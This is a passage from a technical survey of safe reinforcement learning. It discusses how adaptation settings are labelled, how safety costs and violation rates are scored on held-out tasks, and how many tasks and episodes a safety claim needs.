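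A policy with memory can adapt during its very first episode. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot generalisation, because their definition rules out earlier data from the test task and scores a single episode but doesn't restrict what the policy learns within that episode. The label then depends on where an episode ends. Joining twenty 50-step episodes into one of 1,000 steps gives the robot the same amount of time on the wet floor but changes the label from in-context adaptation to zero-shot generalisation. "In-context adaptation within one episode, scored from the first step" is clearer, provided the paper also gives the episode's length. Such a result is still evidence about first use, because every step is scored. A policy without memory that steers around a hazard it detects isn't adapting in this sense, because its rule for choosing actions stays the same.

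Shields complicate the label because safety then depends on the policy and the shield together. If the policy is frozen but engineers fitted the shield to one patient's past glucose readings, the whole system has adapted from logged data. *MESA* (2021) also adapts from logged data. It first trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how risky an action is, on records from environments with various dynamics. It then adapts the critic with a small dataset from the test environment before the agent starts learning there. A full label would mention both the logged data and the later learning.

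The safety filter of Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, is different because its parameters come entirely from the training tasks and are not refitted to the new system. On a new task, the policy and the filter both adapt in context, and the filter judges each proposed action using the history so far. It is less clear when violations start to count. Li and colleagues define safety over every time step, but they also describe a point at which the agent has enough history for "formal deployment or evaluation" to begin. They report the number of unsafe steps per episode without specifying whether those episodes fall before or after that point.

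Another kind of method assumes that the test task is known. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy that is safe across the task distribution and adapt it with a formula designed to keep every later policy safe. The formula requires the advantage of each action on the new task, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average, in both reward and cost. According to Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, the safety guarantee assumes that the test task is known. If engineers know the dynamics and the costs, they can calculate the advantages without running the robot on the new task. "Adaptation to a known task" is then a more accurate label than zero-shot or few-shot, because the policy changes in response to complete information about the task. If the advantages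 come from trial runs, the method is few-shot, and errors in the estimates can undermine the guarantee.

One line of research uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" to describe agents that train without rewards and are given a goal afterwards. Researchers take a large dataset labelled with the new goal's rewards, use least squares to find the vector that best reproduces those rewards, and feed that vector to the policy as an input. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where a policy must perform well on its first attempt with no prior data. The method belongs with adaptation from logged data, even though no network parameters change.

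### Safe exploration

An agent can cause harm while gathering data on a new task, and sometimes it can learn what it needs only by causing harm. In SafeDarkRoom, for example, the agent finds the hidden obstacles only by hitting them. Beck and colleagues describe a robot chef that has to learn its way around a customer's kitchen, where every action risks damaging something. A score for the adapted policy alone leaves out any harm done during learning.

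The property that covers this period is *safe exploration*. Suppose a method uses the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ in turn while it adapts to task $z$. Following Ni and Kamgarpour's definition, it explores safely if every one of them is feasible. In terms of the average cost per episode $J_c$ and the budget $d$, this means

$$J_c(\pi_k, z) \le d \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, m.$$

Violations during training in a simulator do not matter here. The condition has to hold for each policy separately. With a budget of 25 per episode, a robot that has a cost of 100 in each of its first five episodes and 0 in the next fifteen meets the budget on average, but the method does not explore safely, because its early policies have an average cost of 100.

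Even this condition allows individual episodes to exceed the budget, because feasibility depends on the average. Conference slides for *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* describe safe exploration as "no constraint violation during interaction with the test task", which a reader could easily take to mean that no episode exceeds the budget.

A few-shot method has to choose $\pi_1$ before it has any data from the new task, so under this definition $\pi_1$ must already be safe there. Every claim of safe exploration on an unknown task therefore includes a claim that the starting policy is safe zero-shot. If no safe starting policy exists, no method can explore the task safely. The wheeled robot, for example, might start by driving slowly enough to stop in time on any floor it could plausibly meet, and speed up only as evidence accumulates.

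Some safe few-shot methods do not impose this requirement. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) replaces MAML's plain gradient steps with several rounds of constrained policy optimisation, each on new episodes from the task. When training the shared starting parameters, it applies the cost constraint to the adapted policies, whereas Xu and Zhu constrain the starting policy itself. Ni and Kamgarpour observe that Cho and Sun's method does not address safe exploration during the test.

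In-context methods don't update the policy's parameters at test time, but a policy with ten episodes in its context can act quite differently from the same policy with none, so each episode needs its own safety check. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* defines the problem so that the expected cost must stay within the budget in every test episode, including the first.

### Counting the harm

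Suppose a few-shot policy violates its budget in 30% of 20 adaptation episodes and in 1% of episodes afterwards. A zero-shot policy violates the same budget in 5% of episodes throughout. A comparison of the final rates, 1% against 5%, favours the few-shot policy by a factor of five. The expected number of violations depends on how long the robot stays on the task:

| Episodes on the task | Few-shot policy | Zero-shot policy |
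|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 50 |

If adaptation takes $m$ episodes with violation rate $p_a$, the later rate is $p_f$ and the zero-shot rate is $p_0$, the two totals are equal after

$$n = \frac{m\,(p_a - p_f)}{p_0 - p_f}$$

episodes. Here that is $20 \times 0.29 / 0.04 = 145$. A robot that stays in one warehouse for years will pass that point, while one that moves to a new floor every week may not.

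Which policy produces fewer violations depends on the number of episodes per task rather than the fleet's total, because the few-shot policy must adapt again to each new task. If 50 robots each spend 100 episodes in a different warehouse and adapt separately, they would produce about 340 violations with the few-shot policy and 250 with the zero-shot one. A single robot that spends all 5,000 episodes in one warehouse would produce about 56 with the few-shot policy and 250 with the zero-shot one.

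If one violation could kill someone or destroy the robot, the total number of violations over 1,000 episodes does not matter. If episodes are independent, the few-shot policy has a 99.9% chance of at least one violation in its first 20 episodes, compared with 64% for the zero-shot policy. Neither is acceptable, but the few-shot policy would almost certainly commit a violation before reaching the period in which it is safer.

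Where the robot adapts can reverse the comparison. If it practises in a fenced-off part of the warehouse where the hazards are only painted on the floor, the six early violations do no damage. Over the next 80 episodes, the few-shot policy would then cause 0.8 harmful violations on average and the zero-shot policy 4. This works only if the practice area has the same wet floor, since otherwise the robot adapts to the wrong task. A paper needs to report the number of adaptation episodes, the violations during them and the violation rate afterwards so that readers can do this calculation for their own case.

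### First use and later use

A zero-shot result is evidence of how a policy performs when first used on a task of the kind tested. This is the relevant evidence when a trial period is impossible, as with a car on an unfamiliar road. Kirk and colleagues argue that zero-shot performance matters even for policies that will keep learning, because a policy that performs badly at first isn't safe to deploy.

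A few-shot result supports a claim about how a policy behaves after a stated exposure to the new task. The 1% rate in the example would no longer apply if the policy had only 5 episodes on a new floor, or if a cautious operator drove the robot during the 20 episodes and kept it away from hazards. An in-context result likewise applies only after a particular amount of history, and good behaviour in the fiftieth episode is no evidence about the first. A result from adaptation to logged data supports a claim about the new policy's first use, but only on systems that already have comparable records.

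Keeping the parameters fixed also helps when a regulator or manufacturer has to approve a policy. Kirk and colleagues note that verification is likely to be expensive and that every update may require repeating it. Few-shot adaptation would mean a new check for each warehouse. An in-context policy avoids the updates, but its behaviour still depends on its record, so the original check would have to cover the records it might plausibly accumulate.

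## Scoring safety on a new task

After choosing the held-out tasks and deciding when violations start to count, researchers need a rule for judging from the episode costs whether a policy was safe. Most compare the average cost with the budget. Another rule can give the opposite verdict on the same episodes, so the claim that a policy "stayed safe" on new tasks means little unless the paper states its rule.

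### Five criteria

Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode and $d$ for the budget. The main criteria are:

- The *expected cost*, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, which the standard constrained MDP keeps at or below $d$.
- The *violation rate*, $\Pr(C > d)$, the fraction of episodes that exceed the budget.
- The *excess cost*, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - d)]$, the average overshoot, counting zero for episodes within the budget.
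- The *worst-task cost*, $\max_z J_c(\pi, z)$, the average cost on whichever held-out task has the highest.
- The *probability of staying safe throughout*, the fraction of episodes without a single unsafe step.

Three invented policies for the wheeled robot show how much these measures can differ on a single task. Each unsafe step counts as 1 against a budget of 25.

| Episode costs | Expected cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average of worst 10% | Episodes with no unsafe step |
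|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 400 in 5% | 20 | 5% | 18.75 | 200 | 95% |
| 24 in every episode | 24 | 0% | 0 | 24 | 0% |
| 27 in every episode | 27 | 100% | 2 | 27 | 0% |

The erratic policy in the top row is the safest of the three by expected cost, even though it spends 400 steps in the hazards in one episode out of 20. The policy with a cost of 27 in every episode fails on this measure, although it never exceeds the budget by more than 2. The erratic policy ranks last by a wide margin on excess cost. But it is the best if a single unsafe step is a disaster, because the other two have unsafe steps in every episode.

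Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each, with a new layout every time. They then averaged the ten highest-cost episodes, which estimates the *conditional value at risk*, a measure borrowed from finance. On a navigation task with a budget of 25, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. In a later experiment, another method averaged 20 on a box-pushing task, but its worst tenth averaged 204. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in the first experiment kept its worst tenth within the budget. Most of these figures average only two to four training runs, but the overshoots, between 4 and 18 times the budget, are too large to attribute to noise.

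Rare, high-cost episodes also make the average cost hard to measure. *Safety-Gymnasium* evaluates each policy over 10 runs by default. The erratic policy has a 60% chance of incurring zero cost in all ten runs, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise, at least one run has a cost of 400 and the estimate is 40 or more. Ten runs can therefore never produce an estimate near the true value of 20. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that an expected cost can only be estimated, since an exact value would take infinitely many runs.

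The worst-task cost guards against averaging over tasks, which can hide one dangerous map among many easy ones. But when researchers run only a few episodes per task, the worst task may have scored worst by chance. If a policy has a true violation rate of 5% on each of 100 tasks and researchers run 20 episodes on each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one task will show a rate of 20% or more. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the worst task with fresh episodes before drawing conclusions about it.

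### One name, several measures

"Violation rate" can mean the fraction of test episodes over budget or, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the fraction of time steps with a positive cost. Robots with the same per-step rate can be unsafe in most of their episodes or in very few. Suppose 0.1% of a robot's steps are unsafe and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the unsafe steps are independent, about 63% of episodes contain at least one, but if they come in unbroken runs of 50, only 2% do.

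*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts violating episodes during training, so its figure measures how safely the algorithm learns, not how safe the final policy is. It also reports violation magnitude, the average overshoot among violating episodes only, which can rise as a policy gets safer. If nine episodes exceed the budget by 2 and one exceeds it by 100, the magnitude is 11.8. Eliminating the nine mild violations raises it to 100. Excess cost avoids this problem because it averages over all episodes.

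The timing of unsafe steps matters if the task changes while the robot is working, for example when it drives from a dry room onto a wet floor. If the robot takes 50,000 steps on the wet floor, and 20% of the first 1,000 are unsafe but only 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.89%. A reader who saw only that rate would miss the dangerous start. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores the first 1,000 steps after each change separately from steps 3,000 to 5,000, and also reports the highest violation rate in any stretch of 1,000 steps. The task can change again within these windows, so the scores do not isolate recovery from a single change.

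### When no violation is acceptable

A policy can meet an expected-cost budget and still cause harm in every episode. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point this out and use a stricter definition, under which a policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe if the system stays in a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$.

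The two kinds of constraint are related. If each unsafe step costs 1, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}],$$

because an episode with any unsafe steps adds at least 1 to the count. An expected cost of at most 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are entirely safe. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing of the kind. The bound can also be far too strict. A robot that has 50 unsafe steps in 1% of its episodes already achieves 99%, but its expected cost is 0.5, which is 50 times the limit that the bound requires.

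Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that positive budgets suit costs such as battery use or wear, where a little more does only a little more harm. Where any cost means a collision with a person, they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount and require zero cost. They also object that researchers often treat a budget such as 25 as a setting of the algorithm, although it is supposed to describe the problem. This objection is fair for the standard benchmarks, which apply the same budget of 25 to very different robots and hazards. Researchers who reuse that budget should at least explain what 25 unsafe steps would mean for their intended system.

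### Budgets over repeated episodes

A policy that adapts over several episodes on a new task raises a further choice. The budget can apply to each episode or to their average. Two papers from overlapping teams chose differently. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, as noted earlier, applies it to every test episode, while Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which adds a shield to the earlier method, require only

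$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d,$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$ and $K$ is the number of episodes on the task.

Suppose a policy's expected cost is 55 in the first of ten episodes and 5 in each of the other nine. The average is 10, so the policy meets an average budget of 10, but its expected cost in the first episode is more than five times a per-episode budget of 10. Any policy that stays within the per-episode budget in every episode also meets the average budget.

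The average constraint allows more early harm as the test gets longer. If the limit is an average cost of 10 per episode and every later episode costs 5, the first can cost 55 in a test of ten episodes and 255 in a test of 50. Extending a test can therefore turn a failure into a pass without any change in the policy. This is acceptable for a cost like motor wear, which gentler use later can offset, but it makes no sense for injuries.

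Even the per-episode constraint limits only the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget. Moeini and colleagues partly check for this by plotting the highest cost among a task's episodes against the budget, but they average that figure over the test tasks.

### How often and by how much

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of these measures on unseen tasks. Algorithm distillation (AD) trains a Transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, to imitate another agent from records of its learning. If the records show behaviour improving from one episode to the next, the network may learn to improve in the same way on a new task, with its parameters frozen. Safe AD adds costs and a remaining budget to the records. Earlier Safe AD models imitated a Lagrangian algorithm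 and often adapted badly.

The new study replaces that algorithm with a hand-designed teacher that works in two phases. It first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, exploring more when more of the budget remains, and then switches to an expert that uses what the search found. On the grid map, for example, the teacher never repeats a move that incurred a cost, and once it has found the goal, it follows the shortest known path without observed costs. On the running tasks, it speeds up in small steps until it incurs a cost, which shows that it has passed the limit, and then runs at the fastest speed whose known cost fits the remaining budget. The teacher receives only the information that the student will receive. Half of the student's training records come from a strong expert and half from one with roughly half the return.

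The teacher's records also vary the budget. Compared with records that always start from the maximum budget, records with varied budgets raised Safe AD's average return on the grid map by 0.167 and reduced its violation rate by 0.085. On the navigation task with the Point robot, however, varied budgets raised the average cost. The test budgets varied too, so part of any improvement may come from training under conditions closer to the test.

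The study's other addition, A-Lag, adjusts the trained policy during the test. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}(a)$ of each action $a$, and the system chooses actions from

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)},$$

so a larger multiplier $\lambda$ makes costly actions less likely. After episode $k$, with realised cost $C_k$, the multiplier becomes

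$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{d_{\max}},$$

cut off at 0 and at an upper limit $\lambda_{\max}$. Here $\eta$ is a step size and $d_{\max}$ is the largest budget in use. Lagrangian methods update their penalty in the same way, but during training.

On the grid map, $\eta = 1$ and $d_{\max} = 15$. With a budget of 5, a first episode with a total cost of 11 raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.4. An action with a predicted cost of 1 (in the network's scaled units) then loses a third of its weight relative to one with a predicted cost of 0. If the next episode has a total cost of 2, $\lambda$ falls to 0.2. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action. This does not guarantee that the episode's actual cost will fall, because different actions lead to different situations and the network predicts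 only one step ahead.

They tested both methods on versions of the five benchmarks from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, with 30 or 32 held-out tasks in each. Every test task received 15 deployments. Each deployment started with an empty history and its own randomly drawn budget, and lasted 10, 20 or 50 episodes, depending on the benchmark. They ran the whole procedure with three seeds. In the table, return is averaged over the last three episodes, while the other measures cover all episodes.

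| Benchmark | Method | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid map) | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.229 | 0.60 |
| | A-Lag | 0.832 | 3.45 | 0.180 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | Safe AD | 0.173 | 10.04 | 0.139 | 4.20 |
| | A-Lag | 0.164 | 9.69 | 0.137 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | Safe AD | 0.489 | 14.77 | 0.207 | 5.84 |
| | A-Lag | 0.461 | 11.80 | 0.164 | 3.99 |
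| HalfCheetah (running) | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 |
| | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 |
| Ant (running) | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.17 |
| | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 |

A-Lag has the lower mean cost throughout. In HalfCheetah, though, it exceeds its budget more often than Safe AD, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%. Mean cost can miss this because the budgets differ between deployments. An episode that costs 6 is safe under a budget of 10 and a violation under a budget of 3. Kwon and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the violation rate and the excess cost together. An identity links the two:

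$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-d)] = \Pr(C>d)\;\mathbb{E}[C-d \mid C>d].$$

Excess cost is the violation rate times the average overshoot of a violating episode. In Ant, A-Lag violates its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but its average overshoot is about 12, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so the excess cost of both is close to 2.2. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag violates its budget more often than Safe AD, but its average overshoot is about 13, compared with 20 for Safe AD, so its excess cost is lower.

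A third method, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), provides the clearest reason to report both violation rate and excess cost. It also imitates recorded behaviour and takes a target return and a budget as inputs. In Ant, its violation rate is 0.364, almost the same as Safe AD's 0.356, but its excess cost is 40.5, nearly 19 times as high, because its violations overshoot the budget by about 111 on average. A paper that reported only the violation rate would make the two methods look equally safe. Even together, the two measures don't show how the overshoots are distributed, since an average overshoot of 12 could come from many violations of that size or from a few enormous ones. The average of the worst tenth of episodes would help to tell these apart.

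The evidence for A-Lag is weaker than its five wins on mean cost suggest. A-Lag and Safe AD are separately trained networks, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Kwon and colleagues also ran the A-Lag networks with $\lambda$ held at 0. In Ant, these networks already had a lower mean cost than Safe AD. Turning the multiplier on reduced the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. In HalfCheetah, the networks violated their budgets in 18.2% of episodes without the multiplier and less often with it, so the multiplier does not explain why A-Lag did worse than Safe AD there. The multiplier lowered the violation rate in all five benchmarks, though by almost nothing in PointGoal.

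A large number of test episodes can also make a result look more certain than it is. In DarkRoom, each trained network ran for 24,000 test episodes, enough to measure that network precisely, but there were only three networks per method. A-Lag's cost was lower than Safe AD's for all three seeds in only two of the five benchmarks. With other mixtures of strong and weak teachers and half as much data, it was lower in 16 of 25 cases. One exception was Ant with only weak teachers, where A-Lag's average cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

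### Reading safety together with return

CDT had the lowest violation rate in DarkRoom, at 0.108, but it almost never found the goal, so its final return was only 0.010, compared with 0.894 for Safe AD. An earlier Safe AD model never incurred any cost in HalfCheetah, but its return was negative in every episode. Both scored well on safety while performing poorly on the task, as a robot that never moves would, and a table of safety scores alone would rank them at the top.

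Return is therefore part of the evidence for safety. A low cost on a new task is good evidence only if the policy is also doing the task, since otherwise it has not faced the situations in which harm is likely. A milder form of this problem appears in four of the five benchmarks in the table above, where A-Lag has a lower mean cost than Safe AD but also a lower return. A-Lag does not have both a lower violation rate and a higher return in any benchmark. In Ant, its return is 18% lower. A reader cannot tell from these numbers whether A-Lag avoids harm more skilfully or just attempts less.

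One remedy is to compare policies with similar returns, as Tetteh and Fleming do. On a navigation task with many hazards, they tightened the cost constraint in four ways. Each time, the return fell towards zero before the cost of the worst tenth of episodes came near the budget. On simulated running tasks, several methods kept that cost within the budget with a high return. The difference seems to depend on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and productive. This is only a correlation, because all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks.

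Separate averages for cost and return do not show how often a policy completes a task safely. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in half its episodes and stays within its cost budget in half. It might do both in the same episodes, or it might reach the goal only when it exceeds the budget. The averages are the same in both cases, but in the second the robot never completes the task safely. Reporting the fraction of episodes that are both safe and successful distinguishes the two cases. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, only 7% of a policy's episodes were both safe and high-return.

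### Impossible budgets and reference policies

Some test cases are impossible for any policy to complete safely. Suppose the wheeled robot starts in the middle of a hazard and needs at least 12 steps to drive out, but the constraint allows only 10 steps in the hazard. Every policy violates the constraint, so a violation is no evidence that the policy failed to generalise. If 10% of test cases are like this, no method can have a violation rate below 10%, and relative differences between methods look smaller. For example, overall rates of 15% and 12% correspond to 5.6% and 2.2% on the cases that allow a safe episode.

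Whether a budget is achievable can depend on what information the policy has. In DarkRoom, a policy with a map could often reach the goal at zero cost. Without a map, it can reliably meet a budget of zero in the first episode only by staying put. In the Q-barrier experiments, Kwon and colleagues found violations mostly at budgets near zero, where even a small mistake exceeds the limit. Some of those violations may be due more to missing information than to poor decisions. Researchers should calculate the lowest cost achievable by a policy with the same information as the one being tested, and report results for near-zero budgets separately.

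Three reference policies make a score on a new task much easier to interpret. The invented figures below are for the wheeled robot on a wet floor, with a budget of 25.

| Policy | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a dry floor, tested on the wet one | 15 | 40 |
| Trained on the wet floor itself | 17 | 24 |
| Trained only to keep cost as low as possible | 1 | 2 |
| Random actions | 0 | 70 |

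A policy trained on the test task shows what is achievable there. In this example, the policy trained on the wet floor earns a slightly higher return than the dry-floor policy and stays within the budget, so the dry-floor policy's cost of 40 is a failure to generalise. If the wet-floor policy also had a cost of 40, the more likely explanation would be that the task is hard or the training algorithm is weak. The comparison is imperfect because constrained algorithms can exceed the budget even on the task they were trained on. Researchers should therefore train the wet-floor policy with several seeds and report the spread.

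Running the most cautious policy tests whether the budget can be met and how much of a low score could be due to caution alone. This policy sometimes has to act, since a car that stops on a motorway is dangerous and an insulin recommender that does nothing can harm the patient. Wagner and colleagues use a related quantity in their theory, the lowest achievable cost, which is zero only if some policy can avoid all harm. They prove that their method converges to this cost in an idealised setting.

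Running a random policy shows whether the tasks are dangerous. If its average cost is 3, a trained policy with a cost of 5 is under the limit of 25, but that is not evidence that it learned to be safe. The policy trained without a cost signal, described earlier, is a stricter version of this check because it pursues the goal. A random policy also shows how much return comes from chance.

The algorithm-distillation study shows why such references are needed. Its teacher exceeded the budget in about 5% of DarkRoom episodes and, with the strong expert, in 7% of Ant episodes. The student, Safe AD, exceeded it in 23% and 36% respectively. But the teacher's figures come from the training tasks, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the teacher under the student's test conditions. The gap may therefore arise because the student imitated the teacher poorly, because it failed to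 generalise, or because the test tasks are harder for any policy.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap, introduced earlier for return, seems to offer a more direct measure of how well safety carries over. For cost, where higher is worse, it is the test average minus the training average:

$$\text{Gap}_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[J_c(\pi, z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J_c(\pi, z)\big].$$

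The generalisation gap, a policy's cost on new tasks minus its cost in training, measures how much the cost changes, not whether the policy is safe. Under a cost budget of 25, a policy whose cost rises from 5 in training to 20 on new tasks has a gap of 15 but stays within the budget. A policy whose cost rises from 40 to 41 has a gap of 1 but exceeds the budget in both settings. A method can also shrink its gap by getting worse in training while its test results stay the same.

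Kirk and colleagues add two cautions that matter especially for safety. First, the test tasks may be easier or harder than the training tasks, so a gap of zero does not necessarily mean that a policy generalises well. A robot that moves to a floor with more grip, for example, may show a negative gap without having learned anything general. Second, the scores may not be comparable between the two sets. If test episodes are longer, more unsafe steps can accumulate even if their rate is unchanged. If the budgets differ, a gap in cost does not show whether the robot stayed within them. A gap in violation rates handles differing budgets better, provided they are all achievable.

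Kirk and colleagues still find the generalisation gap useful for choosing between methods with similar test scores. It can also matter to someone who plans to use a method on yet another set of tasks and cares more about predictable performance than about the highest average. Kwon and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their "safety generalization gap" in diabetes management refers to the violations on unseen patients, not only to a difference between two averages.

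Comparison with a policy trained on the test tasks also helps to show whether a higher safety cost comes from harder tasks or from failed transfer. Suppose the wheeled robot's average cost is 10 on dry floors and 24 on wet ones. If a robot trained on the wet floors earns the same return there at a cost of 22, then most of the 14-point increase comes from the floor, and better generalisation could have removed only about 2 points.

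## How many held-out tasks a claim needs

Suppose the wheeled robot runs 100 episodes on each of ten new maps and never exceeds its budget. A claim that the robot is safe on new maps covers every map the generator could produce, and the test sampled only ten of them. If the robot always fails on 20% of maps and never on the rest, there is an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) that a sample of ten includes no map where it fails, even if the robot runs 10,000 episodes on each.

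A claim about unseen tasks is a claim about a population of tasks, so the number of tasks in the sample limits what a test can establish. This limit doesn't apply when the population is small enough to test in full. If an operator owns ten warehouses and tests the robot in all of them, the choice of warehouse adds no sampling error, but the result applies only to those ten.

### When no task fails

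Let $p$ be the fraction of tasks in the population on which the policy is unsafe, by whichever criterion the researchers chose in advance. The chance that $n$ independently drawn tasks include no unsafe one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a policy violates no safety constraints on $n$ held-out tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true fraction of tasks where it would violate one is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. If the true fraction were above the bound, a result with no violations would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

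| Tasks tested, none unsafe | Largest fraction of unsafe tasks compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The top rows are realistic, since some diabetes experiments test nine patients per cohort and some other studies test ten tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 17%, compared with 14% in the table, because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error on each side.

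A clean result is even weaker evidence about average cost. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that identical sampled costs can come from a distribution whose mean exceeds the limit, so a valid bound needs a margin even when the sample shows no variation. The wheeled robot can incur up to 1,000 in cost per episode. If it runs one episode on each of ten new maps at zero cost, up to 26% of episodes on new maps could still cost 1,000, for an average of 259. Ruling out an average above 25 without further assumptions would take zero-cost episodes on 119 maps.

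### When some tasks fail

If $k$ of the $n$ tasks turn out to be unsafe, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives the range of failure rates compatible with that count. Its limits are

$$p_{\text{low}} = B_{0.025}(k,\ n-k+1), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = B_{0.975}(k+1,\ n-k),$$

where $B_q(a,b)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of a beta distribution lies. (The lower limit is 0 when $k=0$, and the upper limit is 1 when $k=n$.) With 3 unsafe tasks in 30, the interval runs from 2.1% to 26.5%. With 5 in 100, it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Unlike the common approximation of the mean plus or minus two standard errors, it remains valid for small samples and for rates near zero.

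Under the rule in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a buyer accepts a policy whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below a threshold. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds its cost budget or misses its goal, so a robot that never moves doesn't pass. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 5%, acceptance takes 59 tests with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three.

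The formula assumes independent outcomes, so GS and colleagues draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every episode. If all those episodes took place on one map, the bound would apply only to that map. The simplest way to test a claim about new maps is to run one episode on each of $n$ new maps, which estimates the violation rate on first use. To test whether the policy is feasible on most maps, researchers have to run several episodes on each map to estimate its average cost, and they may still misjudge some maps.

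### Tasks, episodes and seeds

A policy's measured cost varies for three reasons: some tasks are harder than others, episodes on the same task differ by chance, and training with another seed produces another policy. For a single trained policy, only tasks and episodes matter. If $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of its average cost between tasks and $\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}$ is the variance between episodes on one task, then the mean over $T$ tasks with $n$ episodes each has variance

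$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{nT}.$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for success rates and describes $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}/T$ as a floor that repetition cannot lower.

The *design effect* expresses this as a loss of data. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. The variance of the mean is then larger than that of $nT$ independent episodes by a factor of

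$$1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

With 10 tasks, 100 episodes on each and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 20.8, so the 1,000 episodes are worth about 48 independent ones. Adding more episodes on those ten tasks can never raise that number above $T/\rho = 50$. One episode on each of 1,000 tasks would be worth 1,000 independent episodes.

The loss can be severe in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and $\rho$ averages 0.90, so the design effect is about 40. This widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. In safe control, the algorithm-distillation study described earlier ran each network for 24,000 DarkRoom episodes, but on only 32 tasks. If $\rho$ were 0.2 there, those episodes would give about as much information as 160 independent ones.

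In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.48. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure for a population of tasks was 0.073, almost three times as large. When every task has the same number of episodes, the correct standard error is the standard deviation of the per-task average success rates divided by $\sqrt{T}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for groups of unequal size.

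More tasks are not always the better purchase. In a simulator a new map costs almost nothing, so one episode per map is usually best. On hardware, someone has to rebuild the scene. If setting up a task costs as much as $c$ episodes, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

episodes per task. With $c = 25$ and $\rho = 0.2$, that is 10.

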